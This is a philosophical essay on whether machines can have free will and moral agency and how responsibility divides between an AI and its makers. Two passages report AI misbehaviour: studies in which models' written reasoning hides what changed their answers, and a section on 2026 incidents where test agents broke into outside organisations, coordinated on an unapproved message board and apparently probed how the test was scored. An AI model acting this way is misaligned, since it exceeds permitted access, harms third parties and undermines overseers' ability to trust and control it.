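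Martela's examples also show that a machine may have free will in this sense without being a moral agent. Voyager can choose between digging for iron and building a shelter without considering whether it ought to do either, and the drone could meet all three conditions with no moral concerns. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct AI to behave in a certain way, and that they need to know enough moral philosophy to teach it well.

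*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accepts List's conditions as necessary but adds that robust free will requires the capacity to revise one's ultimate ends. It claims that this capacity requires consciousness and reactions such as resentment, which would exclude every current machine. Being able to revise one's ends seems important, even though many people never do it. But it isn't obvious why giving up one aim because it conflicts with another should require feelings.

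### Deliberating or only writing about it

Kant's argument about the idea of freedom applies to every being that has reason and a will, including any machine that has both. If a machine really deliberated about whether to tell a widow the truth, it would have to regard the decision as its own, and the moral law would bind it as it binds us. But a machine could produce the words of a deliberation without deliberating. A novelist can write about a character agonising over whether to leave her husband without facing any such decision, and a language model that writes "I should be honest with her" may likewise not be deciding anything.

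When someone really deliberates, the reasons she considers lead to her conclusion. She then acts on it and stands by it unless she finds a reason to change her mind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks language models can't do this. A model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and a program then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Keshet says that such calculations completely describe how the model works. In his view, its words are about things only in a derived sense, like the words on a road sign, and the model doesn't hold them as its own commitments.

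Drawing a word at random isn't choosing. But if a language model assigns nearly all the probability to words that begin a truthful answer, the draw has little effect on whether the answer is truthful, and we need to know why the model assigned those probabilities. A complete description at one level also doesn't rule out descriptions at other levels. We can describe a person as a biological system and still say that she voted for a reason.

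Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. If a model promises someone that it will always be honest with her, and the next day has no record of the conversation, it can't treat the promise as a reason to act. Engineers could give it a record, but the model would then have to treat that record as a reason to keep the promise, rather than just as more text to continue.

Experiments from 2025 show that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of how it reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

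People also give explanations that leave out what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. We don't conclude from this that people never deliberate, because we have other grounds for thinking they do. With a model, we may have little besides its words. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that "transparency" can mean giving a clear explanation or giving one that matches what happened inside the system, and that a capable system may manage the first without the second.

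Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had already represented words that might end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line with a different rhyme. Something like a plan therefore affected what the model wrote, which is roughly what List's third condition requires. But planning a rhyme is very different from weighing reasons for an action. Developers have also since released much more capable models than the ones in either study.

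A better test would interfere with the internal states behind the reasons a model gives. Suppose it says that it told the widow the truth because she had asked a serious question. Researchers could suppress whatever in the model represents her question as serious and see whether it now comforts her with a lie. If it does, the reason it gave was at least part of why it had been honest. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* proposes a similar test, called ESRA, which disturbs the internal states that a system declares and doesn't treat a convincing performance as enough. Passing such a test would be much better evidence than thoughtful prose that a machine deliberates as people do, but it wouldn't be proof.

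### The Kantian case against machines

Many Kantians think no machine could be a moral agent. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argues that a moral agent must give itself the law it acts on, whereas a machine's "will" is the will of its developers. If the machine does something its developers didn't expect, they treat this as an error and correct it.

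Fedotova concludes that a machine would also lack a sense of duty and what the philosopher Barbara Herman calls moral understanding. Before people can test a plan against the categorical imperative, they have to notice that it raises a moral question, and Herman thinks they learn to notice this through their moral education. Fedotova thinks developers should make sure that a machine obeys the law rather than try to make it moral, since making it moral would require them to choose its principles for it.

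Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from Kant's example of a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. The merchant does what duty requires, but he does it because it is good for business. Manna and Nath think machines are like him, because programmers give machines rules in order to please users, and the machines have no choice about following those rules.

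Much of this repeats the objection from design. The rest is a claim about what motivates the machine. A robot that is honest because honesty pleases its users is like the merchant, and we could test for this by seeing what it does when honesty annoys them. But if it is honest because the widow is entitled to the truth, it is unlike the merchant, whatever its programmers hoped to gain.

Fedotova also says that a machine belongs entirely to the world of nature, while people can think of themselves as also belonging to another world. But Kant didn't think anyone could observe freedom, even in people. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A546–547/B574–575), he says that we find no ground for attributing freedom to lifeless things or animals, but that human beings are aware of their own reason, which tells them what they ought to do. So the ground for treating something as free is its reason, not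 the material it is made of.

The best reply to Fedotova is therefore that a Kantian should treat a machine as free if our evidence that it reasons about what it ought to do is as good as our evidence that other people do. Fedotova could doubt that the evidence will ever be that good, because each of us knows first-hand that human beings can be aware of an obligation, and nobody has such knowledge about machines.

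In a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dieter Schönecker argues that computers can't have practical reason because they feel nothing. On his reading of Kant, people recognise through moral feelings such as respect that the moral law binds them. Kant does say that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead (6:400). But he also says that a being without any sensibility, such as God, couldn't feel respect for the law, because nothing in it would stand in the way of reason (5:76), and he doesn't conclude that such a being has no practical reason. A machine might have no feelings and still make mistakes or have aims that conflict with its duty, and Kant's theory doesn't obviously cover a being like that.

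### Does a moral agent have to be able to feel?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks a moral agent must be able to feel. In "Moral Zombies" (2021), she compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain is like. A machine that feels nothing can have a list of weighted values, but it doesn't value anything, so Véliz concludes that it can't act for moral reasons.

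This argument is persuasive about cruelty. A robot that knows only that people with burns cry out and ask for ointment seems to be missing the main thing about burns, which is what the pain feels like. The robot needn't have felt the same pain, since a midwife who has never given birth can understand why a woman in labour wants relief. Véliz could answer that the midwife has had other pains to go by. But some wrongs involve no pain. Secretly breaking a promise to a dead friend may hurt nobody, and a machine might understand why this is wrong by understanding what promises are for.

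*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), by a doctoral student whom Véliz supervised, is the fullest recent examination of the question. Semler argues that consciousness isn't necessary for moral agency and that machines could in principle be moral agents. Semler also distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose acts can be wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be responsible for those acts. A four-year-old who bites her brother, for example, might be a deontic moral agent but not yet a responsible one.

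According to Semler, existing systems are neither, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally, are barely responsive to moral reasons, and have no moral understanding. List thinks we have good reason to attribute beliefs and goals to many AI systems. Semler denies that existing systems have any, whether we judge by what best explains their behaviour or by what they represent internally. Semler submitted the thesis in January 2025, before Lindsey and colleagues published their findings about rhymes, so the claim about internal representation may need another look.

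Semler thinks consciousness still matters, because a moral agent without it could not fill certain roles in the moral community. If the kind being were such an agent, the neighbour could thank it for deciding to come, but he would be mistaken to think it shared his sadness.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because most of the enemy soldiers belong to a group he hates. He kills only people whom the rules of war allow him to kill, but there is still something wrong with sending him. They also imagine a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harming people but doesn't see harm as a reason against doing anything. Even a weapon that picked its targets perfectly would be rather like the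 sociopath. On one account, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and on another it requires taking something to count in favour of the act. They think machines can't meet either requirement.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, replies that such doubts depend on an outdated picture of machines that can only follow rules their programmers wrote. A program that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to considerations such as the safety of its king. A weapon could likewise train on recordings of battles, with people scoring possible actions as morally better or worse.

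This training might only teach the weapon what the scorers approve of. To find out, we would need cases that the scorers got wrong. If they had overlooked a wounded man in one recording, a weapon that had learned to spare the helpless should hold its fire in a similar scene, but a weapon that had learned to predict the scores might shoot. Some people would still object that a clever sociopath could also work out what a decent soldier would do. The weapon might spare the man because he is helpless, or because getting moral questions right serves some further aim. We could test this too, by removing that aim and seeing whether the weapon still holds its fire.

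Semler thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to existing AI systems even when their answers are accurate. When a judge sends someone to prison, she performs a moral action and can have good or bad reasons for it. If a system without intentions produces the same prison sentence, Semler would call this mere behaviour.

### Could anyone punish it?

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that commits a war crime by deliberately bombing soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He holds that a being is responsible only if others could appropriately punish it. We could destroy the aircraft or keep it from getting what it wants, but he thinks this would be punishment only if the aircraft suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow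 adds that such machines would matter morally too, so sending them to war would defeat the purpose of building them, which was to avoid putting soldiers at risk.

The Gradient's essay answers that a machine would need what it calls machine guilt, a state that represents the robot as having acted wrongly, represents how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to change how it evaluates similar acts. This state need not be painful. People could disable or destroy the robot to condemn what it did, even if this wouldn't strictly be punishment because it didn't harm the robot. If we punish people to deter, educate or condemn, we could pursue the same aims with robots. The essay suggests that if we only want wrongdoers to suffer, we should question how we punish people.

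The essay admits that engineers could leave out the punishment and have the robot revise itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. But a person who feels guilty can also reject criticism she thinks is unfair. A robot that changed whenever an officer blamed it would learn cruelty from a cruel officer as readily as mercy from a kind one. To be answerable, it would have to judge whether the officer was right, and it isn't clear why that would require feeling pain. Sparrow's condition fits basic desert better than it fits answerability. If murderers deserve to suffer for what they did, a machine that can't suffer can't receive what it supposedly deserves. But anyone who prefers Pereboom's moral protest could still ask the machine to explain itself and do better.

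Gogoshin requires much less of a machine than Sparrow does. On Gogoshin's view, praise and blame work mainly as conditioning, and we base them on behavior because we can't observe other people's reasons directly. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would therefore be responsible enough to join the moral community, even though it fell short of moral autonomy.

In Gogoshin's example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match in a bar. The friend's resentment may teach him to keep his promises. But as P. F. Strawson pointed out, resentment responds to people's attitudes. The friend would stop resenting the man on learning that he had stayed to help somebody who had collapsed. So a robot that only followed rules wouldn't meet all the demands we make of people.

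### Which conditions could engineers meet?

| Condition | What engineers could do | What might exclude machines anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, options and control | Build systems whose goals and beliefs make a measurable difference | A requirement that the past leave the choice open |
| Reasons that lead to the decision | Alter those reasons inside the system and see whether the decision changes | Nothing obvious |
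| Lasting commitments | Give the system a memory and make its past promises count | A requirement that its thoughts have meaning of their own, if only living minds can have this |
| Moral understanding | Test it on cases that its trainers got wrong | A requirement that it know what suffering feels like |
| Sentience, including the ability to suffer punishment | Nobody knows | The possibility that only living things can be conscious |

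The first obstacle, free will, is less serious than it looks. If free will requires only that the past leave more than one option open, engineers could provide it by connecting the machine to something random, such as a decaying radioactive atom. Most libertarians require more than chance, and Kant required transcendental freedom. But anyone who excludes machines for lacking such freedom has to assume that humans have it, even though we cannot detect it.

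Consciousness is different, because we know that people have it. Functionalists think that a machine organised in the right way would be conscious whatever it was made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case no ordinary computer could have it, however well it reasoned. We have no agreed test for deciding between these views. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, a machine could be answerable even while this remains uncertain. But if it requires sentience, as Véliz argues, engineers would have to make the machine sentient first, and people could then wrong it by how they used it.

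## Is the maker still responsible if the designed agent is?

Whether a machine is responsible for what it does and whether its maker is responsible are separate questions, so holding the machine responsible does not by itself excuse the maker. Someone who loses her savings to a dishonest machine may expect a single name when she asks who was responsible, but the machine and its maker could both be.

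We already judge a parent's responsibility separately from the child's. A father trains his daughter from childhood to cheat old people out of their savings. By thirty she is good at it, has seen what it does to them and has turned down honest work. Most of us would blame her without excusing him. We would blame only him if he had sent her to a neighbour's door with a forged letter when she was four, and only her if he had brought her up to be honest and she had become a swindler anyway. In each case we look at what each of them did, knew and could have done differently, and we don't reduce his blame because she is also to blame.

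### Is blame a fixed sum?

In *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021), the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls it a fallacy to think that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, which the people responsible have to divide among themselves like a pie. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman is less responsible than if he had acted alone.

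A person is sometimes less responsible when somebody else is involved. If two gunmen shoot someone and it takes both bullets to kill him, Kaiserman thinks each gunman is less responsible for the death, because his shot only contributed to it. But either gunman would also be less responsible if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. On Kaiserman's view, how responsible a person is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between the two.

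Other people can still bring those facts about. If someone slips a man a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent, the man isn't responsible for the harm he does, because he had no control. He would have the same excuse if he had taken the drug by accident. By this reasoning, what a maker does to a designed agent excuses it only if the same thing would excuse it had it happened by chance. Deery and Nahmias can't accept this, because on their view Manny's responsibility for the theft depends partly on Diana's plan.

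Compensation is often a fixed total divided among wrongdoers. If a victim has lost a thousand pounds, most people think the payments to her should add up to a thousand pounds, so the more one wrongdoer pays, the less the others have to. This may be one reason people expect blame to be divided in the same way.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that someone who gets another person to kill can be fully to blame for the killing. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, but Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame as if he had shot Mouzone himself, because either way he moves his tongue or his finger intending and expecting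 this to lead to Mouzone's death, and it does. Omar is presumably fully to blame too, since he has no excuse.

Some philosophers think Stringer would be responsible for the killing only if he had authorised Omar to act for him, as a gang leader does when he gives an order. Blomberg replies that a gang leader's authority matters because it lets him foresee that his men will obey. Someone who knows Omar's character well enough can foresee his actions without giving him orders.

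Blomberg says much the same about Diana. If the act she planned for Ernie is a killing, he thinks she is fully, though perhaps not solely, to blame for it. Deery and Nahmias object that unless she can control for changes in the circumstances, she is merely lucky when her plan succeeds. Blomberg answers that she knows exactly what the circumstances will be, so she doesn't need a plan that would survive changes to them. This suggests that Diana would be to blame for the killing whether or not Ernie is. It doesn't show that Ernie is also to blame, and defenders of manipulation arguments deny that he is.

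If Blomberg is right, a maker's responsibility depends largely on what she intended and could foresee, whereas the agent's depends on its own abilities and perhaps its history. So the neighbour can thank the maker for the kind being's character and the being itself for coming.

### Flew on the creator's blame

In 1955 Antony Flew argued that God could have arranged the world so that everyone freely did right. In *Human Freewill and Divine Predestination* (2003), he discussed a God who arranges for some people to do wrong and then punishes them for it.

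Flew still thought that people could act freely under such a God. In his view, Luther acted of his own free will at Worms, even if God had predestined him to, because nobody forced him. Luther said that a sinner does evil necessarily but willingly, unlike a thief dragged off to punishment. Flew also had a broad view of what counts as acting. Gundogdu (2015), in *On Flew’s Compatibilism and His Objections to Theistic Libertarianism*, describes Flew's example of a bank manager who opens the safe because a robber threatens to kill him. Flew says the manager still makes a choice, unlike a man thrown out of a window. The manager has an excellent excuse, but a predestined murderer lacks it, because he kills willingly and under no threat. So Flew has no obvious reason to deny that the murderer is answerable to his victim's family.

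Flew directs his anger at the creator. He quotes St Paul, who compares God to a potter with a right to make one pot for honour and another for dishonour. He also quotes Aquinas, who taught that God not only gives people the power to will but also causes them to will particular things. Flew is appalled that Aquinas saw no injustice in God punishing people for offences that "their Creator makes them such that they freely choose to commit". Even if the offender is guilty, the creator seems to be in no position to punish him. Stringer would likewise be in no position to lecture Omar about murder, though Omar would be no less guilty.

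A believer can reply that on Flew's own view, a murderer's genes and upbringing may have caused his crime without excusing him. We don't blame the genes, the believer can say, so we shouldn't blame God either. Flew would say that God, unlike a gene, has intentions and knows what he is doing. That is a good reason to hold God answerable, but it gives us no reason to excuse the murderer if Fischer is right that a designer's plans make no difference to Ernie's responsibility.

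### The responsibility gap

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The manufacturer of an ordinary lift can usually do this, but the makers of machines that go on learning after they leave the factory can't. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to blame these makers for what their machines do. If the machines aren't responsible either, nobody is responsible for the harm they do, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either face this gap or give up such machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

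The gap looks smaller once we ask what the maker did. She may not have foreseen that her care robot would learn to lock a client in the bathroom, but she knew when she sold it that she couldn't fully predict its behaviour. If she hardly tested it, or let it control the doors for no good reason, we can blame her for that. Blomberg similarly thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can be responsible for that wrongdoing, though less than fully to blame.

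A maker can also take every reasonable precaution and still release a robot that hurts someone. In that case there may be nobody to blame, as can happen when an extraordinary storm brings down a well-built bridge. Someone still has to pay the victim's hospital bills, but we can decide who should pay without blaming anyone. In many countries, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody can prove that the manufacturer was careless.

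If a robot is answerable, people have someone to ask for reasons, but critics worry that its makers would use it to avoid responsibility themselves. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", a legal status that would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that year in "Of, for, and by the People" that people could use such artificial persons to protect themselves from liability. For example, a company might arrange for a robot with no money to owe all the damages.

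The moral part of this worry is resolved if blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. A robot can then be responsible without its maker becoming any less so, just as the father's guilt doesn't disappear when his daughter is old enough to share it.

The legal part is more serious. Blomberg describes an "autonomy doctrine" in Anglo-American criminal law, under which a second person's free and intentional act breaks the connection between the first person's act and the resulting harm. The second person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, aware of what he is doing and not under pressure. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable for telling Omar the truth. If courts applied this doctrine to a machine they regarded as a free agent, its makers might well escape conviction for crimes they foresaw it would commit.

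Some legal rules work differently. Blomberg says that German courts could convict both Stringer and Omar as perpetrators of the same murder if Stringer had deceived Omar into killing Mouzone, or had ordered him to do it as the head of a criminal organisation. German lawyers call someone in Stringer's position "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". Legislators who wanted to recognise machines as answerable could adopt a similar rule for the machines' makers.

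### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI published its findings in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation the same month. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

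METR investigated why the agents had attacked and thought they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. But METR was explaining the agents' behaviour, not asking them to justify it. The companies had to explain how the break-ins had happened and what they would change, and Hawley's inquiry was into OpenAI. So far, people have treated the developers as answerable.

This doesn't prove that the agents can't be answerable too. Whatever the agents are like, people have good practical reasons to go to the developer, which can pay compensation and change how it trains and tests its systems. When a lorry driver causes a crash at work, the victims often sue his employer, and nobody concludes that the driver isn't a moral agent. To show that OpenAI's agents weren't answerable, we would have to show that they lacked a necessary ability, such as being able to recognise that Hugging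 Face's rights gave them a reason to stay out.

### Does making such an agent wrong it?

A maker may also have to answer to the agent itself. In "Designing People to Serve" (2011), the philosopher Steve Petersen argued that it could be acceptable to create artificial people who want to serve us. As the philosopher John Danaher explains in *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), Petersen sees no important difference between programming an artificial person to want something and having and raising a child. Evolution has in a sense programmed human beings too, though slowly and indirectly, and parents try to steer their children, perhaps towards a religion or the family business. If the two processes don't differ in any important way, we can't object to designing a person just because it involves programming.

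In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) agrees with Mark Walker's objection that a machine programmed to serve can't choose its own life, however happy serving makes it. Balistreri thinks education differs from such programming because people can later reject what they were taught, and because the knowledge and skills they gain give them more choices. Maciej Musiał, drawing on Habermas, had already replied to Petersen that a designed person, unlike a child, can't argue back while someone is shaping her. He also thought she and her designer would find it hard to regard each other as equals.

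Danaher thinks the problem arises when someone designs a person for a narrow purpose, such as doing the ironing, and that it disappears if the aim is to make her good at deciding for herself how to live. He adds that someone who disliked her purpose could perhaps have herself reprogrammed. That wouldn't much help someone designed to love ironing above everything else, because she wouldn't want to change. But Danaher's main point seems right, so Petersen is only partly wrong. A cult can fix a child's values as firmly as an engineer could, and the kind being can question its own habits even though somebody designed it. So the objection applies to methods that leave someone unable to question her values, whether programmers or parents use them.

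Bartek Chomanski argues that people who design servants are manipulative. In *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, Musiał explains that Chomanski takes his idea of manipulativeness from the philosopher Marcia Baron, for whom manipulative people are too ready to arrange things so that others act as they want. A designer who makes the desire to serve as strong as hunger has chosen someone else's career and ignored that person's capacity to reason about it. On this view, the designer has a vice even if the servant has no grounds for complaint.

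Musiał thinks designers would still be manipulative, though less so, if they made artificial workers who could change jobs or stop working altogether. He also thinks it would be manipulative to design people not to want to cause suffering, but accepts that the good it does might justify it. Parents aren't manipulative when they explain and persuade, but a designer can't persuade someone who doesn't exist yet. To avoid manipulation entirely, she would have to create a person with no built-in desires or let an unpredictable algorithm choose the desires, and in either case leave the person able to change their desires later. The algorithm might choose a desire to hurt people, and Musiał doesn't claim that anyone should take this risk.

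The kind being's maker could have avoided the charge only by risking its neighbours' safety. It also isn't clear whom she would have been respecting by doing so, because there was no one whose judgement she could ignore until she had made the being. The charge is more convincing against a designer who ensures that her creation can never question what she gave it, since she is interfering with judgement that it will later have.

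Ryan Tonkens argued in "A Challenge for Machine Ethics" (2009) that building a Kantian machine violates Kantian ethics. He thinks people who build a moral machine should do so only in ways that the machine's own moral theory allows. A machine that met Kant's standards would have to be free and rational, which would make it an end in itself. Engineers would be building it for our benefit, and Tonkens thinks this would treat it merely as a means. If the machine reasoned correctly, it would have to conclude that its makers were wrong to create it.

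The word "merely" is important here. In the passage of *The Metaphysic of Morals* about parents and children (6:280–281), Kant also says that parents bring a person into the world without the child's consent and on their own initiative. He concludes that they must do what they can to make the child content with its condition and may not destroy it as if it were their property, not that they shouldn't have children. A Kantian could likewise say that someone who builds a free and rational machine may hope it will be useful, but may not sell it, or scrap it when a better model comes out. Tonkens could fairly reply that few companies would pay for a machine on these terms, which makes his argument a strong objection to most of the projects that companies would fund. The kind being's maker let it go, so she did not keep it as property, but she would still owe it an honest answer if it asked why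 she had made it care so much about lonely people.
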